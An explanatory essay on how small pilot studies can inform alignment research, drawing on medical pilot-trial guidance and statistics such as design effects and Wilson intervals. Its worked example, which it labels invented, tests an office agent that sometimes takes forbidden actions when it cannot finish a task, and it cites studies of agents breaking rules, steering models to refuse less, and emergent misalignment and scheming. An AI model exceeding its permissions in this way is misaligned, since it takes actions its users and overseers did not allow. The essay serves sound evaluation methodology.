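# What small pilot studies can show in alignment research

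## What is a pilot study, and what would one look like in alignment research?

A pilot study is a small study that researchers run before a larger one, to learn whether the larger one can work and how to set it up. Medicine has the most developed rules for pilot studies. The larger study in medicine is usually a randomised controlled trial, in which researchers assign people at random to a treatment or an alternative and compare the outcomes. Alignment research, the effort to make AI systems behave as the people responsible for them intend, has borrowed the term. For example, a team might write a safety instruction for an AI agent, record a few dozen runs with and without it, and count how often the agent misbehaves. If the agent misbehaves less often with the instruction, an editor, funder or developer has to decide how much weight to give that result.

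### The working vocabulary

An AI agent is a language model that can act by reading files, running commands and sending messages, choosing each step based on the last. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a January 2026 guide from Anthropic, calls one attempt at a task a trial and the complete record of that attempt a transcript, trace or trajectory. A *trajectory* covers everything from the first instruction to the agent's last action.

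A *scenario* is one test situation. Researchers can run the same scenario many times and get different trajectories, because a model's output varies. An *intervention* is a change meant to make the model behave more safely, such as a prompt, a training step or a rule. The trajectories recorded under one condition form an *arm*. Researchers use the arm without the intervention to estimate the *base rate*, which is how often the unwanted behaviour occurs by default.

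The variation between runs can be as large as the differences researchers are looking for. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) compared six coding agents, running each one three times on each of six model set-ups. On four of the six set-ups, the gap between the best and worst agents' averages was about as large as the gap between two runs of the same agent. A count from a small study therefore reflects both the effect and chance, and researchers use a few statistical terms to distinguish them.

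The *effect size* is how much the intervention changes the outcome. If misbehaviour falls from 40% of runs to 30%, the effect is 10 percentage points. A *confidence interval* is a range around such an estimate. If the study were repeated many times, a stated share of these intervals, usually 95%, would contain the true value. The 95% applies to the method over many uses, since any single interval either contains the true value or does not (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016, *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*). According to *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of how people read statistical results, a high proportion overstate how certain it is that a particular interval contains the true value.

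A *p-value* is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the intervention did nothing and every other assumption behind the calculation also held. Greenland and colleagues emphasize those other assumptions. One is that nobody picked the analysis for its result, and a small p-value can come from violating that assumption as well as from a real effect. The p-value is also not the probability that the intervention does nothing, because the calculation already assumes that it does nothing.

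*Power* is the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Halving the effect size quadruples the number of runs needed for the same power. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) estimates that detecting a two-point improvement in an agent's benchmark score with 80% power takes about 9 runs per agent, and detecting a one-point improvement takes 36. Each of those runs yields a percentage score, whereas a single trajectory in a safety test often yields only a yes or a no, which carries much less information.

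### What medicine means by a pilot

For years medical researchers used "pilot" and "feasibility study" loosely, and British funders gave the terms conflicting definitions. In *Defining Feasibility and Pilot Studies in Preparation for Randomised Controlled Trials*, Eldridge, Lancaster and colleagues (2016) tried to fix this by treating the two as separate kinds of study, but the attempt failed. Most of the 93 specialists who answered their survey approved of the separation, but many objected in their comments, and at an open meeting 14 of the 15 people who voted preferred overlapping definitions. When the team examined 27 published studies, they found no design feature that distinguished those labelled "pilot" from those labelled "feasibility".

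Eldridge and colleagues defined pilot studies as a type of feasibility study. Researchers run a *feasibility study* to learn whether a future trial can be done, whether it should go ahead, and if so how. In a *pilot study*, they address the same questions by running the future trial, or part of it, on a smaller scale. For example, one team asked surgeons and patients whether they would accept a trial that assigned people with a hip disorder to surgery or to other treatment. This was a feasibility study but not a pilot, because nobody ran any part of the trial. The abstract of another study described it as a pilot trial, but Eldridge and colleagues excluded it from both categories because its report gave only data on effectiveness and did not make clear that a larger trial was in preparation.

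The reporting checklist that grew out of this work, *CONSORT 2010 statement* (Eldridge, Chan and colleagues, 2016), uses the term *definitive* trial for the larger study, meaning one with adequate power that focuses on whether the treatment works. The pilot's primary aim is to find out whether that larger study is feasible. Authors following the checklist should report any progression criteria, which are thresholds fixed in advance for deciding whether to go ahead.

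In an *external* pilot, the researchers set the pilot data aside and the main study starts from zero. An *internal* pilot is the first stage of the main study, and its data count in the final result. Bond, Lancaster and colleagues (2023), in *Pilot and feasibility studies*, added internal pilots to the 2016 framework. They explain that an internal pilot saves time but suits a study whose design is nearly settled, because after a substantial change the early data effectively come from a different study. Their example is a British trial of a tool for managing muscle and joint pain, which began as an internal pilot. Recruitment fell short, family doctors did not use the tool as planned, and the researchers changed the procedures so much that the pilot effectively became external. Thabane, Ma and colleagues (2010), in *A tutorial on pilot studies*, say that researchers who want to pool pilot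 data with the main data should plan this beforehand and write it into the protocol. Otherwise, researchers can decide to include the pilot data after seeing that it helps their case.

This care over terms had a practical motive. Arain, Campbell and colleagues (2010) report in *What is a pilot or feasibility study?* that, while reviewing research proposals, they had noticed small trials that were designed like large ones but labelled "pilot" because they lacked the power to test anything clinically meaningful. They suspected that the applicants hoped reviewers would be more lenient. In seven medical journals from 2007 and 2008, they found 26 pilot or feasibility studies of interventions, 21 of which tested hypotheses. They also followed up 90 pilots from an earlier review. About half had announced further work, but only 8 of the 90 had led to a main study. Journal editors and other experts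 suggested that researchers may see no need for the main trial after a significant result in the pilot.

Thabane and colleagues heard franker excuses on a research ethics board. Applicants called a study a pilot because they had money for ten patients, because a student was doing it, or because someone else had reached statistical significance with six patients and they were going to use twelve. The objection in medicine is ethical as well as statistical, since a trial too small to answer its question exposes patients to risk and inconvenience for very little benefit. Arain and colleagues point out that calling such a trial a pilot does not make it acceptable.

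### A constructed pilot of 45 trajectories

This example, including its counts, is invented. A team suspects that an office agent will sometimes take actions it has no permission to take when it can't finish a task otherwise. They write a paragraph telling the agent to stop and ask in such cases. Then they build five scenarios that tempt the agent to overstep, and run each scenario three times under each of three conditions, which gives 15 trajectories per condition. A trajectory counts as misbehaviour if the agent takes a forbidden action at any point.

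| Arm | Text added to the agent's instructions | Trajectories | Misbehaved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | none | 15 | 6 | 40% |
| Safety instruction | the paragraph on asking first | 15 | 2 | 13% |
| Placebo | neutral text of equal length | 15 | 5 | 33% |

Four further runs crashed before the agent finished, and the team replaced them, so they started 49 runs to get 45 usable trajectories.

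The pilot needs a placebo arm because any added paragraph changes what the model reads, and that alone might alter its behaviour, whatever the paragraph is about. *SwarmSafe-Delta* (Zhu, 2026) used the same kind of control on teams of agents in which one agent acts after the others have advised it. The acting agent received the real advice, a neutral message in the same format, or nothing. In one set of tasks with four-agent teams, it broke the rules in 21.4% of cases with the real advice, 5.0% with the neutral message and 1.0% with no message. Without the neutral condition, readers would have attributed the whole gap of about 20 points to the content of the advice, although about four of those points also appeared with the neutral message.

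The other parts of the constructed pilot are realistic too. In the tests behind *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a safety warning in the prompt reduced unsafe behaviour for most models, though unevenly across models and kinds of risk. *Holographic Invariant Storage* (2026) includes an experiment labelled a pilot that is far larger than the constructed one, with four models, six conditions and 30 trials of each combination, or 720 in all. Its stated purpose is to show that the method can run from end to end and to help plan a definitive study, not to confirm a result. The constructed pilot is rather careful by the standards of its field. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) criticises research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that a model's developers did not intend, partly on the grounds that studies often lack hypotheses and control conditions. The constructed pilot has one hypothesis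 and two comparison arms.

Even so, results from 15 runs can vary a lot by chance. If the true base rate is exactly 40% and the runs are independent, an assumption that favors the design, a batch of 15 would show exactly six misbehaving trajectories only about one time in five. It would show four or fewer in 22% of batches, and eight or more in 21%.

### How trajectories differ from patients

Medical pilots exist largely because medical trials are slow and expensive. Bond and colleagues cite an average budget of just under £1.2 million for a full trial with British public funding, and about eight years from the first preparatory work to the finished trial. Patients are also hard to recruit. Only half of the publicly funded British trials they discuss from 2004 to 2016 reached their original recruitment target. Experiments on AI agents need no recruitment, and repeating a run takes little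 more than computing time. *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (Fukui, 2026), a single-author paper, reports 1,584 simulations of groups of AI agents in 16 languages.

Pilots can be useful in alignment research even when runs are inexpensive, because they can reveal mistakes in the setup that a large study would repeat many times. Before recording 1,500 runs of agents on computer-security tasks for *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents*, David and Gervais (2026) used separate pilots of 24 runs to check that the test machinery worked. Pilot runs with a strict version of the control software also showed that, under several conditions, failures came mostly from models mishandling the required format for tool commands. With that software, they would have reported these formatting failures as an effect of safety training, so they switched to more forgiving software for all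 the main runs.

A run also puts no patient at risk. Researchers can test agents without real users, and David and Gervais kept theirs in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. They disabled the network unless a task needed a fixed local copy of some resource. This makes the ethical case against underpowered studies much weaker. The remaining objection is that such studies can mislead people, which can do considerable harm if a developer deploys an agent because they trust a safety instruction that does not work.

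The third difference makes piloting harder: a drug stays the same throughout a trial, but an AI model may be replaced by a successor between the pilot and the main study. Anthropic describes teams with good tests moving to a new model within days. An internal pilot then no longer works, because the early and later runs use different models. An external pilot is still useful, since its scenarios and scoring rules can be reused on the new model. Its estimated effect may not carry over, though, given how unevenly safety reminders worked across the models in *ForesightSafety-SAGE*.

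### Three candidate readings

Under a literal reading of the medical definitions, the constructed pilot is a report on feasibility. It shows that the team could build the scenarios, run them and score the results. Four of 49 runs crashed, and the agent misbehaved often enough without the instruction to leave room for a larger study to show a reduction. On this reading, the figures 6, 2 and 5 are by-products.

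The team will probably want to claim more. Misbehaviour dropped from six trajectories to two with the safety instruction but only to five with the placebo, as you would expect if the content of the instruction mattered. They might accept that 15 runs cannot establish the size of the effect but still argue that the pilot shows its direction.

A sceptic will answer that the whole finding rests on four trajectories. The comparison between the instruction and no intervention has a p-value of about 0.2 and a 95% confidence interval that includes zero. All 45 runs also come from the same five scenarios, written by people who hoped the instruction would work. On this view, the pilot gives readers no reason to change their minds about whether the instruction helps.

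## What can a pilot show about feasibility?

Medical guidance supports the literal reading. Eldridge and colleagues wrote their checklist for pilot trials by taking the standard checklist for full trials and changing each item that did not fit. Researchers report the estimated effect on each outcome in a full trial, but in a pilot they report a result, with its uncertainty, for each question they set out to answer, such as how many eligible patients agreed to take part. They also explain why they chose their number of participants, instead of giving a sample-size calculation. Eldridge and colleagues marked two items as not applicable to pilots, namely the methods for subgroup analyses and the advice to give effects in both absolute and relative terms.

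Some researchers draw the line less sharply. *Consolidated guidance for behavioral intervention pilot and feasibility studies* (Pfledderer, von Klinggraeff et al., 2024) condenses advice from 161 publications into 20 topics, including preliminary impact. Fifty specialists rated their agreement with the advice on each topic from 0 to 10. The advice on preliminary impact averaged 7.6, the second lowest score, and the advice on keeping participants in the study averaged 8.8, the highest. On either view, feasibility comes first, because nobody can interpret a difference between arms if runs crashed more often in one arm than another or the graders could not agree on what counts as misbehaviour.

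Medical pilots mostly check recruitment and retention. *Progression from external pilot to definitive randomised controlled trial* (Mellor, Eddy and colleagues, 2021) found that, among 160 publications with criteria for going ahead to a full trial, 71% used recruitment and 66% used retention. Of these two, only retention has a counterpart in a study of agents, which is the share of runs that finish. Such a study also has to check the base rate, the delivery of the intervention, the grading and the cost.

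### Completion

In the constructed pilot, 45 of 49 runs (92%) finished. The 95% confidence interval by Wilson's method is about 81% to 97%. This interval contains every possible true rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, with the standard error calculated separately for each possible rate. The simpler textbook formula calculates the standard error from the observed rate alone. It gives a range from 84% to more than 99%, which is too optimistic for a small sample with a rate near 100%.

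The team should also report the crashes by arm, with reasons, as Eldridge and colleagues ask authors to do for patients who drop out. Suppose all four crashes happened in the arm with the safety instruction, each time just as the agent was about to overstep. Counting them as misbehaviour would turn 2 of 15 into 6 of 19, or 32%, and most of the apparent benefit would disappear. Readers could not see this possibility if the team replaced the crashed runs without reporting them.

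### A usable base rate

A run can finish without testing what it was meant to test. In *OPENAGENTSAFETY*, Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues (2025) gave agents based on seven language models 356 tasks involving real software in a sandbox. According to an AI judge, in roughly 35% to 49% of tasks, depending on the model, the agents failed before they could do anything unsafe. For example, some could not log in to a website or download the file they were supposed to misuse. These figures are probably too high. In a sample of GPT-4o trajectories, the judge classified 42.4% as early failures, while human annotators classified 20.7% that way. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and Vijayvargiya and colleagues expected more capable ones to get further. But even at the human annotators' rate, a pilot with 15 runs per arm would lose about three runs from each, which is a lot for such a small sample.

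If a team counts only forbidden actions, these early failures look like safe behaviour. Suppose the agent misbehaved in 6 of the 15 runs without the intervention, and 5 of the 15 never reached the tempting step. The rate of misbehaviour was then 40% across all runs, but 60% across the 10 that reached that step. The team should report both figures but compare the arms using all runs, because the safety instruction may lead the agent to stop and ask before it reaches the tempting step. Dropping those runs would remove some of the instruction's successes.

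The base rate of misbehavior has to be high enough for an intervention to reduce it noticeably. But if the agent misbehaves nearly every time, the scenario may push so hard that even a useful instruction makes no visible difference. In the constructed pilot, the agent misbehaved in 6 of 15 runs. The Wilson interval for that rate is 20% to 64%, which is wide but entirely within a workable range. If the true rate were 5%, the agent would misbehave in three or more runs in only about 4% of 15-run pilots.

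A team may rewrite its scenarios until the base rate is workable. The resulting rate applies to those scenarios and is weak evidence of how often the agent oversteps in ordinary office work.

### Delivery of the intervention

Medical researchers check whether patients took the drug or attended the sessions. The equivalent check for a safety instruction is whether the text was in the model's context when it made the relevant choice. A configuration error can leave the instruction out, and some agent software shortens the early part of a long conversation. The team can search each log from the instruction arm for the exact text at the tempting step, and confirm that it is absent from the other two arms. If they skip this, they may conclude that an instruction does not work when the agent never received it.

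Two studies from 2026 built such checks into their software. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) tested agents serving simulated customers and varied whether the agents' policies, tool descriptions and error messages were in English or Chinese. Before admitting an arm, the software compared every document with the version the arm was supposed to use. *Present but Rescaled* (Pinto, 2026) studied steering, which adds a signal to a model's internal activations to change its behaviour. The aim was mainly to make the model refuse fewer harmful requests. Before each experimental run, Pinto confirmed that the signal was altering the model's computations.

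### Agreement between graders

Two graders should score the trajectories independently, without knowing which arm each came from. The plain percentage of agreement can flatter them. Suppose each grader flags 13 of the 45 trajectories and they disagree on four. They agree on 91%, but two graders who flagged 13 trajectories each at random would already agree on about 59%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

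$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.911 - 0.589}{1 - 0.589} \approx 0.78$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Many researchers would call 0.78 good, but the gap between the instruction and no-intervention arms is also four trajectories, so the main result could depend on the disputed cases.

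Some behaviours are easier to grade reliably than others. Chen used a mechanical rule to measure how often an agent "collapsed", meaning that it stopped making progress. Labels from a language model of a different family, which was not told the hypothesis, matched the rule's on 98.1% of 210 trajectories, for a kappa of 0.96. In the study by Vijayvargiya and colleagues, two human experts agreed with each other on 94% of trajectories, but the AI judge's labels differed from the human labels on 39%. The judge labelled 36% of the trajectories unsafe and the humans labelled 72% unsafe, so a team relying on the judge would have estimated half the base rate that the humans found.

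Graders can also agree and all be wrong. The benchmark Chen used checks an agent's work by running the correct solution in the same database, and it did not undo the changes afterwards. Chen's software then scored the run, so it often credited the agent with the correct solution's changes. An agent that did nothing but say goodbye would have passed the database check. When Chen replayed 4,320 runs against a clean database, the success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%, and a different agent ranked first.

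A pilot is a good time to catch such a fault, because the test needs only a few trajectories with known answers. Chen's checks include an episode that accomplishes nothing, which must fail, and the reference solution, which must pass. The team in the constructed example could write one trajectory in which the agent takes a forbidden action and one in which it stops to ask, then check whether they are scored differently.

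### Cost per trajectory

The budget should include crashed runs and human time. If each run costs $3 in computing, the 49 runs cost $147, or about $3.27 for each of the 45 usable trajectories. At that rate, a main study with 600 usable trajectories would cost about $1,960 in computing. If a grader needs ten minutes per trajectory, grading would take 100 hours, or 200 hours if two people grade each one. A team that learns this from its pilot can look for a faster way of grading and check it against the human grades it already has.

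### Why 49 runs can settle completion but not the effect

The standard error, roughly the typical distance between an estimate and the true value, is about 4 percentage points for the completion rate and about 15 points for the difference between the instruction and no-intervention arms. The difference is estimated less precisely because each arm has only 15 runs, while the completion rate uses all 49, and because the sampling errors of both arms contribute to it. Rates near 100% also vary less from sample to sample than rates near 50%. To estimate the difference as precisely as the completion rate, the team would need about 230 runs per arm.

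The two questions also need different levels of precision. Suppose the main study needs 400 usable trajectories. If the true completion rate is 97%, the team must start about 413 runs, and if it is 81%, about 495. Either way the study can go ahead, with a somewhat different budget. But the 95% interval for the instruction's effect runs from a 5-point increase in misbehaviour to a 53-point reduction. A developer would reject the instruction at one end of that range and adopt it at the other.

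Both calculations assume the runs are independent. If all four crashes came from a single scenario, for example, the 49 runs would provide much less evidence about completion in new scenarios.

### Progression criteria

A team judges these results against the progression criteria that it fixed before the pilot. Mellor and colleagues warn that criteria written after the results are known can be biased, since researchers can then set the bar just below what they achieved. The simplest criterion is a single threshold. A traffic-light scheme has three zones: green means go ahead, amber means go ahead after changes, and red means stop. The team in the constructed example could have written this set before its first run:

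| Measure | Green | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started runs that finish | 85% or more | 70–84% | below 70% |
| Runs without the intervention that reach the tempting step | 80% or more | 60–79% | below 60% |
| Misbehaviour without the intervention | 20–80% | 5–19% or 81–95% | below 5% or above 95% |
| Safety instruction present at the tempting step | every run in its arm | missing from some, for a reason the team can fix | missing from some, for unknown reasons |
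| Agreement between graders (kappa) | 0.80 or more | 0.60–0.79 | below 0.60 |
| Cost per usable trajectory | up to $10 | $10–20 | more than $20 |

These thresholds are invented, but a real pilot should have a reason for each threshold it sets. For example, a team might require 85% of runs to finish because its budget allows it to start only about 18% more runs than it needs.

The constructed pilot's completion rate of 92% is green. The lower end of its interval, 81%, is amber, but the risk of a serious mistake is small, because a pilot of 49 runs would reach the green threshold only about 1% of the time if the true completion rate were 70%. The base rate of 40% is also green. The kappa of 0.78 is amber, so the team would clarify its definition of a forbidden action and have the graders score the trajectories again before starting the main study.

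None of the criteria depends on whether the instruction reduced misbehaviour, so the decision would be the same if the agent had misbehaved six times with the instruction instead of twice. Of the 160 publications that Mellor and colleagues examined, only four based their criteria on signs that the treatment worked.

Many medical pilots state no criteria. Mellor and colleagues cite an earlier review in which fewer than 20% of pilot protocols from 2013 to 2017 reported clear criteria. In their own search, they excluded 251 publications because they could find no explicit criteria, and another 118 that gave only a target for recruitment or sample size. Of the 160 that remained, only 28% gave a reason for any of their thresholds.

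Teams do not always follow their criteria, either. In the review, teams planned to proceed to a full trial after 30 of the 37 completed pilots, but only 17 of the 37 had met all their criteria. So teams planned to go ahead after at least 13 pilots that had missed a criterion. Some may have had good reasons, such as knowing how to fix the problem. An amber zone would have let them say in advance which shortfalls they could accept, but only two of the 37 pilots used a traffic-light scheme.

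Dentistry did worse. *The reporting of pilot and feasibility studies* (Khan, Brar and colleagues, 2022) examined 111 such studies published in leading dental journals from 2017 to 2020 and found that none had progression criteria. Only about half stated an intention to assess feasibility. Slightly more (53%) tested hypotheses without warning readers about how far the results would generalise. Most (83%) said that a future trial was needed, but only 9% stated a plan to run one or seek funding for it.

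Much of a pilot's value is that it can show when a full study isn't feasible. Khan and colleagues cite an estimate from a British public funding programme that 89 pilot and feasibility studies saved about £20 million that would otherwise have been spent on trials that could not work.

### Stopping rules in AI studies

Some AI researchers do use pilots this way. Chen planned to include an agent from a second vendor in the airline tasks, but this agent collapsed in none of its 120 pilot runs. Chen dropped the arm under a stopping rule registered beforehand, but still reported the change as a deviation from the planned design because it came after the pilot data. An experiment on what makes collapse more or less common would have had little to measure in this agent, though 120 runs without a collapse do not prove that it never collapses. Dropping the arm halved the experiment to 1,200 runs,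 so a pilot of 120 runs probably saved about 1,200 more. However, Chen could no longer check whether the findings held for an independent model.

Pinto tested a model as an agent only if steering shifted its refusal rate by 25 to 60 percentage points in a pilot in ordinary chat. Pinto also used this pilot to fix each model's settings, so that nobody could adjust them later to improve the agent results. Three of the nine models passed on the first attempt. Another three passed a registered second attempt that varied the signal strength in finer steps, much as a study in the amber zone goes ahead after a change. Pinto dropped the remaining three.

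Those three failed for different reasons. One model refused only 12.1% of harmful requests before steering, so no strength of steering could lower that rate by 25 points. Another refused 97.5%, and any signal strong enough to change its behaviour removed nearly all its refusals, leaving no intermediate range to study. The third passed in chat, but as an agent it stopped refusing almost entirely at both strengths tested. In a later version of the paper, Pinto attributed the three missing estimates to the range of strengths tested, not to the models. That explanation fits the second and third models better than the first. A red result can therefore come from the pilot's settings, and a team should establish the cause before it abandons the larger study.

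## How much independent evidence do 45 trajectories contain?

The standard error of 15 percentage points for the difference between the instruction and no-intervention arms assumes that every run is independent evidence. But the constructed pilot has only five scenarios, and some tempt the agent more than others. Suppose the misbehaving runs, out of three in each cell, fell like this:

| Scenario | No intervention | Safety instruction | Placebo |
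|---|---|---|---|
| File in a locked folder | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Invoice above the agent's limit | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Expired password | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Email to a whole department | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old records in the way | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 6 | 2 | 5 |

Without the instruction, the agent overstepped in all three runs of the locked-folder scenario and in none of the three runs of the email scenario. In each scenario, someone who had seen the first run could have guessed the results of the other two.

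Real agents also tend to get the same outcome each time they attempt a task. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) analyses runs of 26 AI models on 228 software tasks, collected by the research non-profit METR. When the runs are grouped by model and task, every run has the same outcome in 83% of the groups. That figure would be about 60% if the runs were independent and their chance of success depended only on the model and on how long the task takes a person.

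Whether this matters depends on the claim. If the team only wants to know how often the agent oversteps in these five scenarios, it can treat its 15 runs as 15 independent observations, because the model's randomness is the only source of chance variation. *PhysDesignBench* (2026) takes this approach for an agent that attempted 26 engineering tasks three times each. With the tasks held fixed, the 95% interval for the agent's average score is narrow, from 0.305 to 0.326, but it applies only to that agent on those 26 tasks. If the team wants to draw conclusions about office work in general, its scenarios are a sample of five from all the situations that could arise.

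### The design effect

The *intraclass correlation*, written ρ, measures how alike runs of the same scenario are. It is the share of the total variation that comes from differences between scenarios. When ρ = 0, two runs of the same scenario are no more alike than runs of different scenarios, and when ρ = 1, runs of the same scenario always agree. If the agent misbehaves in 40% of runs overall and ρ is 0.5, then seeing it misbehave in one run of a scenario raises the chance that it misbehaves in another run of that scenario to 70%.

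The *design effect* is the factor by which this resemblance inflates the variance of an average:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

Here m is the number of runs per scenario. The *effective sample size* is the number of runs divided by the design effect. It tells us how many independent runs would carry the same information. With m = 3 and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 2, so the 15 runs in each arm carry as much information as 7.5 independent runs, and the 45 runs across the three arms carry as much as 22.5.

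The figure of 22.5 is too high for some questions because it treats each arm as if it had its own five scenarios. For a question about all 45 runs together, such as how often the agent finishes, each scenario has nine runs. If runs of the same scenario are as alike across arms as within an arm, then at ρ = 0.5 the design effect is 5 and the effective sample size is 9. Repeating the scenarios more often would barely help. With 100 runs of each scenario, the effective sample size would be 9.9, and no number of repeats could raise it above 10.

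The usual estimate of ρ from the 15 runs without the intervention is 0.52, but five scenarios are too few to estimate it well. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues had much more data in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025). They ran two models 64 times on each question in GAIA, a benchmark that requires reasoning and tool use, and found values of ρ from 0.30 to 0.77. Fifteen runs over five scenarios would provide as much evidence as about nine independent runs if ρ were 0.30, and about six if it were 0.77. Their scores measure correct answers, so ρ could be different for misbehaviour.

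A small ρ can matter when m is large. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the example of test prompts written from templates, with 25 per template. Even if ρ is only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4. The same could apply to the pilot's scenarios, since one team wrote all five and may have reused the same kind of temptation.

At the other extreme, a model set to give its most likely answer each time produces nearly identical runs. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, used 225 short stories and 6,750 runs. By its own calculation, counting the runs as independent would have made the standard errors about 5.5 times too small.

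This mistake is easy to make. Mustahsan and colleagues give a formula that correctly separates variation between questions from variation between runs, but they also give a simpler standard error that counts every run as independent. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* describes a published safety disclosure in which the developer scored 1,640 responses, five for each prompt, but counted prompts rather than responses when reporting the failures. It also says that almost no disclosure states its unit of analysis together with ρ or the effective sample size.

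Runs may also resemble each other because they happened at the same time, for instance during a server fault. To check for this, Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, compared pairs of runs of the same task from the same batch with pairs from different batches in two releases of METR's data. The extra correlation within batches was close to zero in both, at −0.04 in the newer release (95% interval −0.18 to 0.09) and 0.01 in the older one (−0.11 to 0.12). This is weak evidence that batches don't matter, because in Zhao's simulations the test detected a true extra correlation of 0.1 only 5% to 13% of the time. A team that runs one arm on Monday and another on Tuesday cannot tell whether a difference between them comes from the instruction or the day. It can avoid much of this problem by running all arms together in random order, as Zhao did in a separate set of experiments.

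### What pairing recovers

All three arms of the constructed pilot used the same scenarios, so the team can compare them scenario by scenario. The effective sample size of a single arm doesn't reflect this advantage. For example, the locked folder is tempting with or without the instruction, and subtracting one arm's result from the other's removes the effect of that shared temptation.

With the instruction, two fewer runs misbehaved in the folder scenario than with no intervention, one fewer in each of the invoice and password scenarios, and the same number in the other two. The standard error of the average difference, calculated from these five values, is about 12 percentage points. It would be about 22 points if each arm had used its own five scenarios and ρ were 0.5. Pairing the arms by scenario therefore reduced the standard error by slightly more than clustering had increased it.

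Repeated runs of a scenario count as independent evidence of the instruction's effect only to the extent that the instruction works equally well in every scenario. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) applies the design effect to paired differences, where ρ measures how much the effect varies from task to task. If the instruction lowers misbehaviour by the same amount in every scenario, this ρ is zero and every repeat counts in full. If it works for folders but not for invoices, more runs of the same scenarios will not show how well it works in others. The instruction could not reduce misbehaviour in the email and records scenarios, because the agent never misbehaved there without it.

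Researchers should also measure how much pairing helps before they rely on it. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) describes a planned study with three runs per arm from each starting point. An earlier version assumed a correlation that would make pairing helpful, and estimated that its smaller experiments could detect effects as small as 8 to 12 points. Without that assumption, the smallest detectable effects rose to roughly 20 points or more.

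The harder limit is the number of scenarios. A *sign test* counts how many scenarios favour the instruction and ignores ties. If the instruction did nothing, each remaining scenario would be equally likely to favour either arm. The chance that all five would agree, in either direction, is

$$p = 2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^5 = 0.0625$$

So even a perfect result in five scenarios misses the conventional threshold of 0.05, however many runs each scenario has. Six out of six would give a p-value of 0.031. The constructed pilot cannot have a perfect result, because favouring the instruction in all five scenarios would take a gap of at least five trajectories, and its gap is four. With three scenarios in favour and two ties, its p-value is 0.25.

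Zhao's experiments show the same approach with enough scenarios. The first tested whether a language model working through chains of arithmetic made more mistakes in the first 24 steps when the chain had 48 steps instead of 24. The model attempted 100 chains eight times at each length. It did worse on the longer version of 65 chains, better on 17 and equally well on 18, and averaged 15.5 percentage points lower on the longer versions. If length made no difference, a split as uneven as 65 to 17 would be extremely unlikely.

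### Runs, scenarios, training seeds and models

Researchers can repeat an experiment at several levels, and each supports a different claim.

| New runs, scenarios, training or models | Claim it can support | Number in the constructed pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Runs of the same scenario | The agent usually behaves this way in this scenario | 3 per arm |
| Scenarios | The result extends to similar situations | 5 |
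| Training with new random seeds | The training method has this effect | does not apply |
| Models | The result extends beyond one model | 1 |

The third level matters when the intervention is fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). A random seed determines the chance elements of training, such as the order of the examples, so two models trained by the same method with different seeds can behave differently. A team that records 10,000 trajectories from one fine-tuned model learns a great deal about that model but has only one observation of the training method.

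Suppose misbehaviour rates vary between training seeds with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. If a team compares one fine-tuned model with the original, its estimate of the method's effect has a standard error of at least 8 points, even with unlimited trajectories. The team can't estimate the variation between seeds from a single training run, so its confidence interval will leave it out. This variation is less of a problem for a developer who plans to deploy that exact model, because the trajectories come from the product itself.

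The safety instruction in the constructed pilot involves no training, but the pilot tests only one wording of it. It therefore can't show whether telling agents to ask first works in general.

Zhao's results show how much can change between sets of chains and between models. On the same steps under the same conditions, the first model failed 1.8% of the time in one set of 100 chains and 5.4% in another. The loss from longer chains appeared in four separate sets of chains and on a second model, but one component of it was less consistent. When asked for more steps without a longer input, which also meant dropping a sentence from the prompt, the first model lost 4 points in one experiment and 1 in another, while the second model lost 11.

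A single paper may need several units of analysis. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) studies how training a model on narrow bad examples can make it misbehave more widely. In one measurement, 670 rows come from 52 distinct units. In another, counting rows as independent would have inflated the sample size more than a hundredfold.

### Which intervals hold at this size

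The textbook interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the fact that averages of many independent observations approximately follow a bell curve (the central limit theorem). The instruction arm had 2 misbehaving runs out of 15, which gives an interval from −4% to 31%, even though a rate can't be negative. If all 15 runs had ended the same way, the interval would have shrunk to a single point.

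Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, used simulated data to measure how often such intervals contain the true success rate. They drew 100 true rates at random, generated 200 datasets for each rate at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), and repeated the whole procedure five times. Even with 100 questions, textbook 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The *bootstrap*, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, also gave intervals that were too narrow in small samples.

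Two methods worked at every sample size tested, Wilson's interval and a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all rates from 0% to 100% as equally likely. Both give about 4% to 38% for the instruction arm. The main simulation gave the Bayesian method an advantage, because Bowyer and colleagues drew the true rates from the same distribution that the method assumes. When they drew the rates from other distributions, the Bayesian method's coverage was generally still at least as good as the textbook method's.

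Wilson's interval still assumes independent runs. Putting the effective sample size of 7.5 into the formula widens the interval for the instruction arm to about 2% to 49%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* points out that this is only an approximation. Modelling the clusters themselves is better. In the simulations with clustered questions, only a Bayesian method that did this had the right coverage, but there too, the data came from the model that the method assumed. With five scenarios, a Bayesian result would depend heavily on the starting assumptions.

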